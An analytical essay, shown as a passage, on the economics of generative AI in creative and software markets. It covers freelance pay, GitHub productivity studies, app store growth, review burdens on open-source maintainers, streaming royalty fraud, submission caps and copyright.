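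Writers' pay can also fall sharply while rates per word stay the same, because clients change what they order. Suppose a client who used to buy a 1,000-word article for $250 to $450 now generates a draft and pays the same writer to correct it. At the association's copyediting rates, the writer receives $30 to $40, about 90% less, though neither the writing rate nor the copyediting rate has changed. Correcting takes less time than writing, so hourly pay falls by less, but the writer needs many more clients to fill a week. Translators face the same problem when clients send them machine output to fix.

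### Work that leaves no price

Price statistics are based on sales, so they leave out product descriptions that a shop writes for itself with AI. The shop's accounts include the AI subscription that replaced purchased descriptions, but the bill does not separate product descriptions from the staff's other uses of the model.

The missing work also distorts the average price of what remains, as it did for budgets on freelance sites. Suppose a company buys 60 simple articles a year at $100 each and 40 difficult ones at $350 each. It then starts generating the simple ones with AI for five cents each, and its writers cut the price of difficult ones by 10%, to $315, for fear of losing those too. The average price the company pays writers per article rises from $200 to $315.

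| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price of an article bought from a writer | $200 | $315 | +58% |
| Price of a difficult article | $350 | $315 | −10% |
| Cost of all 100 articles | $20,000 | $12,603 | −37% |
| Total pay to writers | $20,000 | $12,600 | −37% |

All four figures are correct, but a newspaper could use the first to report, wrongly, that writers' rates are soaring. Statisticians usually try to avoid this error by following the price of the same item over time, which gives the second figure. That is better, but it ignores the 60 articles that no longer have a price. The cost of all 100 articles is the best measure of what the client gained, if the AI articles are as good as the old ones and staff time is negligible.

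The mix of jobs can greatly affect price comparisons. Chin and colleagues found that AI-related jobs on Upwork paid hourly rates about 9% higher than other jobs, but only 1.5% higher after controlling for the kind of work and the month of posting. Most of the apparent premium comes from the kinds of work that clients label as AI-related.

The average price fell on Mihuashi because cheap orders arrived and rose among the company's articles because cheap orders left, so neither change measures how much an individual artist or writer earned. Researchers would need to track the rates the same freelancers charge for the same kind of job, and ask former clients what they did instead of hiring the freelancers. Spending records like Ramp's show that a client has stopped paying, but not what, if anything, replaced the work.

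## From written code to software that people use

In software, researchers can look more closely at whether nearly free drafts become finished work that people use. Many programmers keep their work on GitHub, the main site for storing and sharing code, which records each step between writing a program and releasing it.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, combined these records for more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's data on who used GitHub's AI tools. They compared three generations of tools. Autocomplete, which GitHub launched in 2022, suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents, which spread from early 2025, edit whole files while the developer watches. Autonomous agents, which followed a few months later, work on a task alone and then propose a change.

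Developers often try a new tool at the start of a busy spell, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the tool's effect. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a developer who had been about as active over the previous 12 weeks and was also busy on the matching day. They drew these matches from exactly one year earlier, because by 2025 many apparent non-users were probably using AI privately. They compared the pairs 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

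In the table, a commit is a saved bundle of related changes, and a pull request is a request for the people who run a project to accept a change. "Projects" means the projects a developer contributed to, and a release is a version packaged for users.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,630% |
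| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | +30% |

A 180% rise in commits comes with about 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Agents tend to write long-winded code, which inflates the first row, but the gains also shrink between commits and releases, which wordiness affects much less.

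The 180% is an average of each developer's percentage change, so people who code little have a large influence on it. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but total commits rise 11%. Among the most active quarter of developers, the three effects add up to about 90%.

Some of the measured gain may still come from people adopting the tools during busy spells. When Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to Docker, a tool without AI for packaging software, its adopters made 23% more commits, well below the 109% for interactive agents. The sample includes only people who started by December 2025, so it excludes those who took up agents with the stronger models of 2026.

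Releases are the weakest measure. The percentages cover only developers who had published a release shortly before adopting the tool, which leaves out anyone whose first release came afterwards. A count also ignores how much each release improves the software. A team that publishes monthly will have 12 releases a year however fast it codes, though each one may contain twice as many improvements. Part of the gap between 180% and 30% could therefore reflect improvements that the count doesn't capture.

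### The weak link

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to weak links, steps that AI does not speed up and that therefore limit total output. Someone still has to review the code, fit it into the rest of the program and decide when it is ready for users.

How tightly that step limits output depends on how easily code can replace the human effort that follows. Demirer and colleagues estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.25, which means that if code became 1% cheaper relative to human effort, producers would use only 0.25% more code for each hour of that effort.

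A simple version of their model has two inputs, A for the work that AI speeds up and H for human effort, both starting at 1. With equal weights, chosen here for illustration, output is

(0.5·A⁻³ + 0.5·H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 is calculated from the elasticity as (0.25 − 1)/0.25. Suppose A rises to 2.8, matching the 180% rise in commits, and H stays at 1. The first term shrinks from 0.5 to about 0.02, so the sum is about 0.52. Output is then 1.24, a rise of 24%. If A grows without limit, the first term disappears and output is 0.5^(−1/3), or 1.26. Unlimited free code therefore raises output by at most 26%, and AI that makes people 2.8 times as fast delivers nearly all of that gain.

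In the full model, work passes through five steps after the code is written, and each step loses some of the gain. Demirer and colleagues fitted the model to the autocomplete results and found a weight of about 0.75 on the work arriving from the previous step. With that weight, unlimited input could raise a single step's output by at most 59%, but over all five steps unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9.5%. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, which suggests that they also help with later steps, such as preparing changes for review.

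These numbers are rough. Demirer and colleagues chose two parameters to fit five data points, and they describe the exercise as suggestive rather than as a measurement of how software gets made.

The ceiling rises if people get more done in the later steps. If H rose to 1.5 while A rose to 2.8, output would grow by 80% instead of 24%. An employer could raise H by hiring reviewers or by moving programmers from writing code to testing it, but the formula excludes this adjustment because it holds H fixed. According to Eastwood in *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer similarly advises managers to make teams smaller and shift people towards merging, releasing and maintaining software.

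The maximum gain also rises if AI's code needs less checking, because code can then replace human effort more easily. In the equal-weights formula, the maximum is 100% at an elasticity of 0.5 and 700% at 0.75, and there is no maximum at 1 or above. If AI could do every step without a person, H would drop out of the formula. Autonomous agents already do more of the steps, preparing pull requests as well as writing code.

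### New apps and their audiences

A release on GitHub may have no users, so Demirer and colleagues also counted new programs in four marketplaces. Apple's App Store had between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month in 2023 and 2024, and about 100,000 in April 2026. Google's Play Store had been shrinking for years and had 42,000 new apps in January 2025, but later recovered to about 60,000 a month. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

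Usage of new programs did not rise. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new programs received in their first three months, and the totals were flat or falling on the App Store, the Play Store and Chrome. On the App Store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%.

They conclude that the extra apps have not even given people better matches for their tastes, because apps that did would attract at least a modest audience. That goes further than the evidence. If monthly releases rose from 40,000 to 70,000 while the share reaching ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number reaching ten ratings would rise from 8,400 to 9,800. Even with total usage flat, some people could have switched to an app that suits them better.

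Newer counts suggest a larger increase than the "moderate" one that Demirer and colleagues report. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimates that about 600,000 new apps reached the App Store in 2025, up 30%, and about 560,000 in the first half of 2026, double the number a year earlier. These figures come from *‘Vibecoded’ apps are flooding the App Store. Is that good for Apple?* (2026), a *New York Times* story reprinted in The Star. Tilley's *The Vibe Coding Effect?* gives Sensor Tower's count for the first quarter of 2026 as 235,800, which leaves about 108,000 a month for the second quarter.

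The monthly counts agree well with the study's figure for April, so the data do not conflict. "Moderate" describes growth across four marketplaces, of which the App Store grew fastest. The 30% rise in releases is also per existing developer, while the stores count everyone's apps, including those of first-time developers. With 30% more apps per developer, a 54% increase in the number of developers would double the total.

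Newcomers are part of the surge. Much of it comes from vibe coding, in which a person describes a program and an AI tool writes it. Marco Pérez, a software engineer in Chicago who had never made a mobile app, spent seven weeks on a news reader that earned about $500 from 1,300 downloads. Pérez's next app, which turns photos into digital postage stamps, took about a week and earned $3,000 from 20,000 downloads. Each new developer adds human effort as well as AI's, so more developers can produce more apps even if there is a limit to how many each can make.

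App Store downloads grew by only 2% in the first half of 2026, to 17.6 billion, while the number of new apps doubled. This extends the study's finding into months that its usage data barely cover, though the download figure includes old apps as well as new.

Spending is growing a little faster. *App Store-Umsätze* (Schwarzenbach, 2026) gives Sensor Tower's worldwide figures for mobile apps in the second quarter of 2026. Revenue from apps other than games rose 14.6% to $24.4 billion, and revenue from games fell 4.5% to $19.2 billion, for an overall rise of about 5%. Generative AI apps drove much of the growth, so that growth is poor evidence that people are paying for the hundreds of thousands of small new apps.

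Low quality may be one reason for the small audiences, though MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* gives some evidence against this. Its writer, who reviews apps for the site, has received a flood of pitches since late 2025 without noticing a meaningful drop in quality. But developers who pitch to reviewers probably care more about their apps than most. Another possible reason is that people don't find the good apps, and Demirer and colleagues cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

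The stores and public GitHub records don't cover software that a company builds for its own staff, or a small program that one person makes to organise recipes. Such programs can be useful even if nobody else uses them, so the marketplace figures probably understate the value of cheap code.

### How open-source maintainers earn a living

Most new programs, including those that AI writes, rely on open-source libraries of ready-made components. A library's maintainers, the volunteers and employees who look after it, rarely charge for the code. Some earn money from paid add-ons, support contracts or sponsors, and others gain a reputation that leads to jobs. These rewards are easier to earn when users know who made the library.

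An AI agent can pick a library and install it without its user ever reading the library's website. Suppose 10,000 developers a year visit the site, and one in a hundred buys a $200 add-on there, which brings the maintainer $20,000. If agents then double the number of programs that use the library, but only 4,000 developers still visit the site, that income falls to $8,000 at the same purchase rate.

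*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model of this problem. In the model, agents raise productivity by making it cheaper to build on existing code, but they also reduce the contact with users from which maintainers earn their returns. If that contact is maintainers' only source of income, wider use of agents means that fewer people start and share projects, the supply and quality of open-source software fall, and society ends up worse off despite the gain in productivity.

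The result depends heavily on the assumption that maintainers earn money only through direct contact with users, such as visits to a project's website. A company that relies on a library can instead pay someone to maintain it, and that income does not depend on website visits. The model shows a risk to projects funded through direct contact with users, but it does not measure how many projects are funded this way. Koren and colleagues conclude that open source could survive at its present scale if maintainers were paid very differently.

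*AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a warning from authors at the ACM, a computing society, that coding tools are adding to maintainers' work while many projects already lack reliable funding for upkeep.

### The cost of reviewing

The added work is mostly review. Wiles (2026), in *Open Source Maintainership in an LLM world*, recalls that contributing code used to take enough effort to limit the number of contributions. The effort of writing a novel once had the same effect.

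The filter mattered because it made reviewing worthwhile. When a maintainer spent an hour checking a change that had taken a stranger ten hours, the project gained ten hours of free labour. If the stranger only types one sentence to an agent and the check still takes an hour, the project gains almost nothing, since the maintainer could have typed the sentence.

Andrew Lamb helps maintain Apache DataFusion, an open-source engine for querying data. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) reports that the project's open pull requests rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October. The monthly number of first-time contributors more than tripled between June and October. One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours. On some days, automatic tests that used to start within a minute or two waited more than seven hours to start.

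Careful review still improves the code. In one case, Lamb's questions about a change of more than 1,200 lines led to a 191-line version that was easier to understand. But review is slow, and Lamb concludes that while code is now effectively free to write, "reviewer capacity from people who understand the system remains scarce."

Some of the flood of AI-generated contributions to software projects comes from job seekers. Neil (2026) calls accepted contributions a kind of currency in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, because recruiters look at them when they screen programmers. A developer can now ask an AI model to find projects, find faults in them and submit fixes, without using the software. If enough people do this, recruiters will presumably stop trusting these contributions, and honest beginners will lose a way to prove their skill.

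Complaints are common, but there is less evidence from across many projects. Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, examined contributions that maintainers flagged as low-quality AI output. Their number rose from mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026. Projects rarely accepted them, and contributors disclosed AI use in only 14% of cases. The later decline need not mean that the problem eased, because maintainers may have stopped flagging. At DataFusion, the queue was still growing in December. Some maintainers flagged contributions on little more than a feeling that they looked like AI.

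Large projects suffer most, according to a Linux Foundation survey that Zorz (2026) describes in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*. Their maintainers now rank burnout as their top concern. Project size may explain why Miguel de Icaza, who maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building text-based command windows, is more cheerful. De Icaza (2026) estimates in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* that about 80% of SwiftTerm's pull requests involve AI. The early ones were wrong or superficial, but over the past year most have come close to a proper fix. Users used to report a bug and wait until de Icaza had a free evening, but now many send a fix.

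Larger projects are restricting outside contributions. DataFusion limits outsiders to three open pull requests each, asks agents not to contribute without meaningful human oversight, and runs tests on the contributors' own computing allowance. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, reports that the project behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, has stopped paying for reports of security flaws. GitHub now lets maintainers decide who may submit changes. Chiang argues that such limits reduce the volume of submissions but don't solve the problem of trust, because the malicious code in two well-known attacks came from accounts that the projects already trusted, and catching it would have taken more reviewers.

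It is unclear where those reviewers will come from. Lamb, a maintainer, explains in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026) that newcomers used to get priority because projects needed programmers and teaching them was an investment in the community. Lamb now gives priority to people who use the software, and thinks AI tools teach beginners better than overworked maintainers can. AI tools may well teach programming better, but judging whether a change suits a particular project takes years of familiarity with it, and newcomers used to gain that familiarity by having their own changes reviewed.

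## How platforms and readers ration attention

Herbert Simon, an economist and computer scientist, argued in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971) that information consumes the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He concluded that most of the cost of information falls on its recipients. If AI writes an article for five cents and it takes five minutes to read, a reader who values an hour at $12 spends a dollar of time on it, twenty times the cost of writing it.

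Simon also argued that a computer reduces the demands on people's attention only if it takes in more information than it gives out. An AI model meets this condition when it condenses a hundred reports into one page, but not when it expands a single idea into a ten-page report.

### The search cost of one more work

Each producer ignores the search time that one more work adds for everyone else, a problem economists call congestion. Suppose a website has 10,000 readers, and each takes one second to skip an article they don't want. Together they lose almost three hours, worth about $33 at $12 an hour. If the article earns $1 from advertising, the publisher profits from it when the draft costs five cents but not when it costs $350.

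The loss depends heavily on how many people see the article. If the site ranks it so low that only ten readers see it, they lose ten seconds in total, worth about three cents.

*Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, the simulation in which the middle tier of creators disappears, includes a congestion term. A buyer's net benefit from a work is

θq − p − β ln(1 + ηD)

Here q is the work's quality, θ is how much the buyer cares about quality, p is the price, and D is the amount of AI work on the market. The last term is the buyer's loss from clutter. The number η converts AI work into clutter, and β measures how much clutter bothers buyers. Because of the logarithm, the loss rises by the same amount each time 1 + ηD doubles.

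The table applies the formula with η = 1 to a buyer who would gain $3 from a novel if there were no AI work.

| Amount of AI work (D) | Net benefit if β = 0.5 | Net benefit if β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| 1 | $2.65 | $1.61 |
| 3 | $2.31 | $0.23 |
| 7 | $1.96 | −$1.16 (buys nothing) |

The model's conclusion about welfare depends on β in the same way. Total welfare rises steadily as AI work spreads when β is 0.5, but further expansion sharply reduces it when β is 2.5 or more. Yukun Zhang and Tianyang Zhang, who built the model, set β at 2 in their baseline because that value makes welfare rise and then fall. The model therefore cannot show whether any real market has too much AI work unless someone measures β.

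Even in the baseline comparison, welfare is 3.6 times as high as before AI. The same results include a 72% fall in the average price, which is impossible because the cheapest work on sale costs only 53% less than the old price. The prices and market shares imply a fall of about 42%.

Some of the other assumptions are also doubtful. One is that only AI works cause clutter, although a bad book by a person gets in the way just as much. Another is that clutter makes every buyer worse off, even one who already knows which author they want.

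Zhang and Zhang propose taxing each AI work for the clutter it adds, at a rate of βη/(1 + ηD), where D is the amount of AI work. With β = 2 and η = 1, the tax would be $2 when there is almost no AI work and 25 cents when D is 7. The tax falls as AI work increases because the model assumes that harm from clutter grows logarithmically, so each extra work does less harm than the one before. That may suit a reader scrolling past titles, but not a review queue, where each submission delays everyone behind it and delays grow quickly as reviewers run out of hours.

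### Shared royalty pools

In music, new tracks can also directly reduce what existing ones earn. Subscription services typically set aside part of their revenue and divide it among rights holders in proportion to plays. Suppose this royalty pool holds $1 million for a month. If AI tracks get 5% of plays, the owners of all other music receive $950,000, losing $50,000 even though nobody has copied their work.

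Human musicians lose the same amount whether AI plays replace plays of their music or add to them. Suppose listeners play human-made tracks 95 million times a month, then add 5 million plays of AI music to fall asleep to. The human-made tracks are played as often as before, but each play now earns 1 cent instead of 1.05 cents, so the musicians lose $50,000. They would break even only if AI music attracted enough new subscribers to add about $52,600 to the pool. A reader who buys an extra AI novel, by contrast, pays extra for it.

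The latest figures from music services suggest a much smaller loss so far. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports that the French service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. These tracks account for 1% to 3% of plays, and up to 85% of those plays were fraudulent in 2025. Deezer pays no royalties on plays it identifies as fraudulent. Apple Music's figures come from an April interview with its vice president Oliver Schusser, reported by AppleInsider.

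| Service | AI share of new tracks | AI share of plays | Loss to others from a $1 million pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer, all plays | More than 50% on peak days | 1–3% | $10,000–$30,000 |
| Deezer, if 85% of AI plays are fraudulent and excluded | Same | About 0.15–0.46% | $1,500–$4,600 |
| Apple Music | More than a third | Under 0.5% | Under $5,000 |

The gap between uploads and plays makes AI music look less popular than it is, because most plays go to older songs. If tracks from the past year got a tenth of all plays, AI tracks with 0.5% of all plays would have 5% of the plays for new tracks. Both companies also rely on their own detection tools, which may miss some AI tracks, and Deezer also sells its tool. Deezer's figures cover only fully AI-generated music, so a song with an AI backing track and a human singer would not count.

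Deezer also keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, which must reduce their share of plays. On Spotify, the Velvet Sundown, an AI project posing as a human band, collected millions of plays within weeks in 2025 and appeared in users' personalised playlists, according to Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026).

A newer Deezer figure is compatible with AI-generated music making up a very small share of listening. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that of more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% already had a fully AI-generated track in their library. If 1% of tracks in people's libraries were AI-generated and spread at random, 57% of listeners with 84 saved tracks would have at least one.

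Tubefilter (2026) reports an estimate by the group SlopTracker that 49 AI uploaders have taken about $2.5 million from real musicians, or roughly $51,000 per uploader. That average is a lot of money for a working musician. The total is a tiny part of what streaming services pay out, though it excludes AI uploaders the group did not track.

### Why fraud and AI music go together

Fraudsters can profit from a shared pool because it is divided by share of total plays. Suppose 1,000 subscribers each pay $10 a month, of which $7 goes into the pool. In a month, 999 of them play 500 tracks each. The other is a fraudster whose software plays the fraudster's own 31-second tracks around the clock, about 83,600 times a month. The fraudster collects 14% of the $7,000 pool, or about $1,000, for a $10 subscription.

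A streaming service would soon notice if one account played the same song tens of thousands of times. AI helps fraudsters spread fake plays over thousands of tracks, so that no single track attracts attention. In 2024 federal prosecutors in New York accused a North Carolina musician of collecting more than $10 million in royalties this way, using bots to play hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs.

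Apple Music removed two billion fraudulent plays from its royalty calculations in 2025 (Ross, 2026, *Apple Music says it demonetised two billion “fraudulent” music streams last year*). The plays, not all of which were of AI music, would have earned about $17 million, or 0.85 cents each. Schusser called fraud a "zero-sum game", which is accurate if the royalty pool is fixed. Apple has since doubled its penalties from 5–25% of the royalties at stake to 10–50% (Music In Africa, *Apple Music flags 2 billion fraudulent streams amid AI audio surge*).

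Another solution is to divide each subscriber's fee only among the artists that subscriber plays. The fraudster in the example could then get back at most $7 of the $10. SoundCloud has paid some independent artists this way since 2021. The change would also move money from artists whose fans listen all day to those whose fans listen less, so some honest musicians would lose income.

### Ranking and labels

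Services mostly ration attention by ranking. Deezer removed more than 42 million AI tracks from its recommendations between January 2025 and August 2026. In July 2026 it began deleting AI tracks that were linked to fraud or that nobody had played for six months, as the Hungarian site PCWPlus reports in *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*. Spotify's filter targets mass uploads, duplicates and tracks that run just past the 30 seconds a play needs to earn royalties, among other things, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify has deleted 75m+ ‘spammy tracks’*. Spotify did not say how many of the 75 million spam tracks it deleted were AI-made.

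Ranking hides most AI-made tracks from listeners, but its mistakes can hurt musicians. If a service receives 90,000 human-made tracks a day and its detector wrongly flags one in a thousand, almost 33,000 a year would be left out of recommendations, and a new musician might never learn why nobody was listening.

Labeling AI music lets listeners decide whether to hear it. In Deezer's survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 80% wanted clear labels on AI music, but only 41% of streaming users wanted to filter out fully AI-generated tracks, and 61% would listen to one out of curiosity. Deezer plans to let users exclude AI music from search results before the end of 2026.

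Listeners need help telling AI songs from human-made ones. In Deezer's 2025 survey, 97% failed a blind test with two AI songs and one human-made song. If passing meant classifying all three correctly, random guessing would have led to failure only 87.5% of the time. Listeners may have shared a mistake, such as assuming that a song they liked was human-made, as respondents did with pictures and poems.

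Uploaders have a reason to leave off an AI label if it would lose them listeners. Apple's tags were optional when it introduced them in March 2026. In August it told record labels and distributors that they must tag anything in which AI created "a material portion", according to Alston (2026), in *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks*. Listeners are due to see the labels later this year. Apple can check the tags against its own detector, but people could still dispute whether a song is "material" AI work if its writer used AI only for the drums.

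Charts also ration attention, since people use them to decide what to hear. In July, the major record companies asked for a worldwide ban on AI songs in charts, as Tate (2026) reports in *Major labels call for AI slop songs to be banned*. The companies have a commercial interest in a ban because they compete with AI songs for chart places, but 60% of the people in Deezer's survey also wanted to keep fully AI-generated songs out.

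### Caps, fees and identity checks

Ranking does little for editors and moderators who must look at every submission. arXiv, a free online archive where scientists post papers, often before peer review, received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 requests for help from its staff and volunteer moderators, about 22 for every 100 papers. On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Boboris (2026) calls the limit a "stopgap" in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*.

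闻乐 (2026) notes that a rejected paper still uses up one of the two places because moderators had to read it. This gives authors a reason to send only their best work and to stop splitting one study into several thin papers. But the limit applies to the person who submits, and the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large teams to get around it by taking turns submitting.

Submissions rose anyway, to about 42,000 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too short to judge the cap, since the total might have been higher without it. But a cap like this can have only a limited effect. Suppose 950 scientists submit one paper each a month and 50 submit six each, for a total of 1,250. A cap of two cuts the total to 1,050, or by 16%. If the 50 have co-authors submit their extra papers, the total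 doesn't fall at all. A cap also doesn't stop growth that comes from new submitters.

In 2025, the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, similarly limited each lead researcher to six grant applications a year. One researcher had submitted more than 40 in a single round.

Amazon's limit is far looser. Since September 2023 it has let self-publishing authors release up to three new titles a day. At that rate, about 3,300 accounts could publish all 300,000 e-books that now appear each month, and the author with 456 titles and 37 ratings could have published them all in five months. The cap may stop an automated upload of thousands of books, but it is still far above the rate at which a person could write books without AI.

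Upload fees help separate careful work from mass production. A $5 fee per track adds little to the cost of a song that took a musician a month, but someone who uploads 10,000 AI tracks would pay $50,000. The fee would also deter some poor or casual musicians, and it would not stop a fraudster who expects to earn $20 from each track. Chaimanowong's review of economic models cites one by Yuan and colleagues (2025) in which a platform should charge for AI use, because otherwise many low-quality creators adopt AI and the best creators leave.

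Since 2024, Spotify has paid no royalties for tracks with fewer than 1,000 plays in the previous 12 months. Uploading a mass of barely played tracks therefore earns no royalties, but the rule also takes small sums from musicians with few fans.

Caps and fees work only if people cannot open new accounts freely, so platforms are also checking identity. Spotify introduced badges for verified artists in April 2026 and later announced an "AI Persona" badge for invented ones. According to Spotify (2026), the second badge describes the artist's public identity, not how the music was made, so a real person with a verified profile can still upload AI tracks. Scammers have also put fake songs on real artists' pages to collect royalties (Bonk, 2026), so some songs on a verified page may not be genuine.

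### Applications that no longer show effort

Readers also save attention by treating effort as a sign of quality. Suppose 20 people apply for a job and five would do it well. Four of those five study the advert and write a tailored letter, and so do three of the other 15. If the employer reads only the seven tailored letters, 57% of them come from strong candidates, compared with 25% of all applications. Once AI writes a tailored letter for everyone, the employer has 20 tailored letters to read, and only 25% come from strong candidates.

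Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found that clients on Freelancer.com were willing to pay considerably more for freelancers whose proposals closely fitted the job before large language models, but not afterwards. They then built a model of the market and simulated what would happen if proposals carried no information about ability. In the simulation, clients hired the ablest fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures describe an extreme case, since real proposals may still reveal something about ability.

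*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied a freelance platform that gave some users an AI tool for writing cover letters. Users with the tool sent better-fitting letters and got more replies. But the link between a letter's fit and its chance of a reply weakened by 51%, and employers relied more on past work. This is another form of congestion, because each freelancer gains from using the tool but makes letters less useful to everyone.

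The shift towards past work ought to favour established freelancers, but Siddiq and Zhang found that a strong Upwork profile now brings less extra work. Perhaps clients give a good record more weight when they choose among applicants, but hire for fewer of the jobs where one matters. Newcomers are worse off in either case, because a thoughtful letter was one of the few things they could offer without a record.

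*Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi et al., 2025) found that researchers who took up AI writing tools then posted 24% to 89% more papers, depending on their field and background. Complex writing used to be a sign of a better paper, but among papers written with AI it was a sign of a worse one. A moderator who used polished prose as a quick guide to quality would now be misled.

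### Search answers and publishers' traffic

Search engines save readers attention by answering questions directly. In March 2025 the Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when it showed none. They clicked on a source inside the summary in 1% of the visits where one appeared. Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of question, such as long ones, so the summaries might not cause all of the difference.

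News publishers have reported large losses of search traffic. Google search traffic to more than 2,500 news sites fell by about a third between November 2024 and November 2025, according to Chartbeat data in a Reuters Institute report. Pew's results can explain only part of that drop. Summaries appeared in about 18% of searches in its study, and if clicks on those searches fell from 15% to 8%, total clicks would fall by only about 8%. For a drop of a third, summaries would have to appear in about 70% of searches. Summaries have spread since March 2025, and some people now ask chatbots instead of searching. The comparison also starts in the month of an American presidential election, which makes later months look poor for news. In August 2025, Google disputed claims of large losses and said that total clicks to websites were roughly stable.

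A modest loss of readers can still stop a publisher from commissioning an article. Suppose an article costs $350, earns one cent per reader and has 40,000 readers, half of them from search. It makes a profit of $50. If half the search visitors read a summary on the results page instead, the article has 30,000 readers and loses $50. The summary passes Simon's test because it condenses several articles into a paragraph. But it reduces the income of the articles it depends on, much as coding agents reduce visits to the websites of the libraries they depend on.

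### Paying people when the platform can generate content

*GenAI vs. Human Creators* (Ai, Simchi-Levi and Xu, 2025) models how a platform that can generate its own content decides how much human work to buy. The platform needs a given quantity of content in each field, such as sport or pop music. It buys some from people, and AI uses that work to produce more at negligible cost. If people supply x works, AI adds μx^γ, where μ measures how much AI can make from them and γ is between 0 and 1, so each additional human work increases AI output by less than the one before.

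Suppose a platform with one field needs 100 works, and γ is 0.5. If μ is 15, the platform buys 25 works from people and AI makes the other 75, since 15 × √25 = 75. If AI improves until μ is 48, the platform buys four works from people and AI makes 96. Ai and colleagues prove that no field loses its human creators entirely, but people can still lose most of the work, as they do here.

The result also follows largely from the assumption, in the one-field example, that AI produces nothing without new human work. A real platform could use a model trained on existing work. A more interesting finding is that a platform may buy more work than its audience wants in fields whose work improves AI in other fields, as pictures help to train video models. Ai and colleagues also find that buying through a data broker lowers both the platform's revenue and total welfare, because creators can infer from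 large public contracts how much the buyers value their work.

*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) considers a platform that cannot tell human work from AI work. Its creators can make work by hand at a cost or use what a free AI model produces. The AI model produces too much of some kinds of work and too little of others. As a remedy, Chaimanowong proposes a fixed bonus for any work that earns more than a set amount.

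Suppose pictures of a common type earn $4 each and pictures of a neglected type earn $13, but AI produces the neglected type only one time in ten. An AI picture then earns $4.90 on average. An artist who spends $9.50 worth of time drawing the neglected type nets $3.50, so using AI pays better. If the platform adds a $2 bonus for any picture that earns at least $10, the artist nets $5.50 and the AI user averages $5.10. Drawing by hand now pays better, and the platform doesn't need to know how each picture was made. As more artists draw the neglected type, its earnings fall until the two options pay the same.

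Chaimanowong finds that such a bonus can raise the platform's profit by giving audiences a better mix. However, the platform also pays it on AI pictures that qualify by luck and on work that people would have made anyway. The scheme also assumes that creators cannot easily steer AI towards neglected types, which becomes less realistic as models get better at following instructions. On a music service, a fraudster could use fake plays to push tracks over the threshold and collect the bonus as well as the royalties.

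Chaimanowong also cites a model by Luo, Manzoor and Yang (2025) in which creators are better off when a platform compensates them for its use of AI, but the platform earns most by paying them nothing.

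## Models of who should own and be paid for creative work

How much a platform has to pay creators depends partly on copyright, which lets the maker of a work stop others from copying it. *An Economic Analysis of Copyright Law* (Landes and Posner, 1989) sets out the standard economic case for this right. If anyone may copy a book, competition pushes its price down to the cost of making another copy, and the author never recovers the cost of producing the first one.

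Copyright lets an author charge more than the cost of a copy, but the higher price shuts out some readers. Suppose an e-book takes $6,000 worth of an author's time, copies cost nothing, and 2,000 people might read it, and the most they would pay ranges evenly from nothing to $12. With copyright, the author charges $6, sells 1,000 copies and breaks even. The buyers get a consumer surplus of $3,000. The other 1,000 would have gained $3,000 from free copies. Without copyright, all 2,000 could read the book for free, but nobody would have a financial reason to write it.

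Stronger copyright does not always help authors, because they borrow from earlier works. Landes and Posner use this to explain why copyright covers an author's words but not ideas or techniques, such as the sonnet form. They thought it fairly safe to leave techniques unprotected, partly because a technique is harder to copy well than a finished work. AI weakens that argument, because fine-tuning a model to imitate a living novelist is now cheap.

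### The case for less protection

If the author in the example uses AI to make the book for $600, a price of 31 cents would cover the cost, and nearly everyone who wanted the book could read it. But an author with copyright will still charge $6, make a profit of $5,400 and shut out 1,000 readers. Copyright made the book possible when it cost $6,000 to make, but at the lower cost it mostly raises the price.

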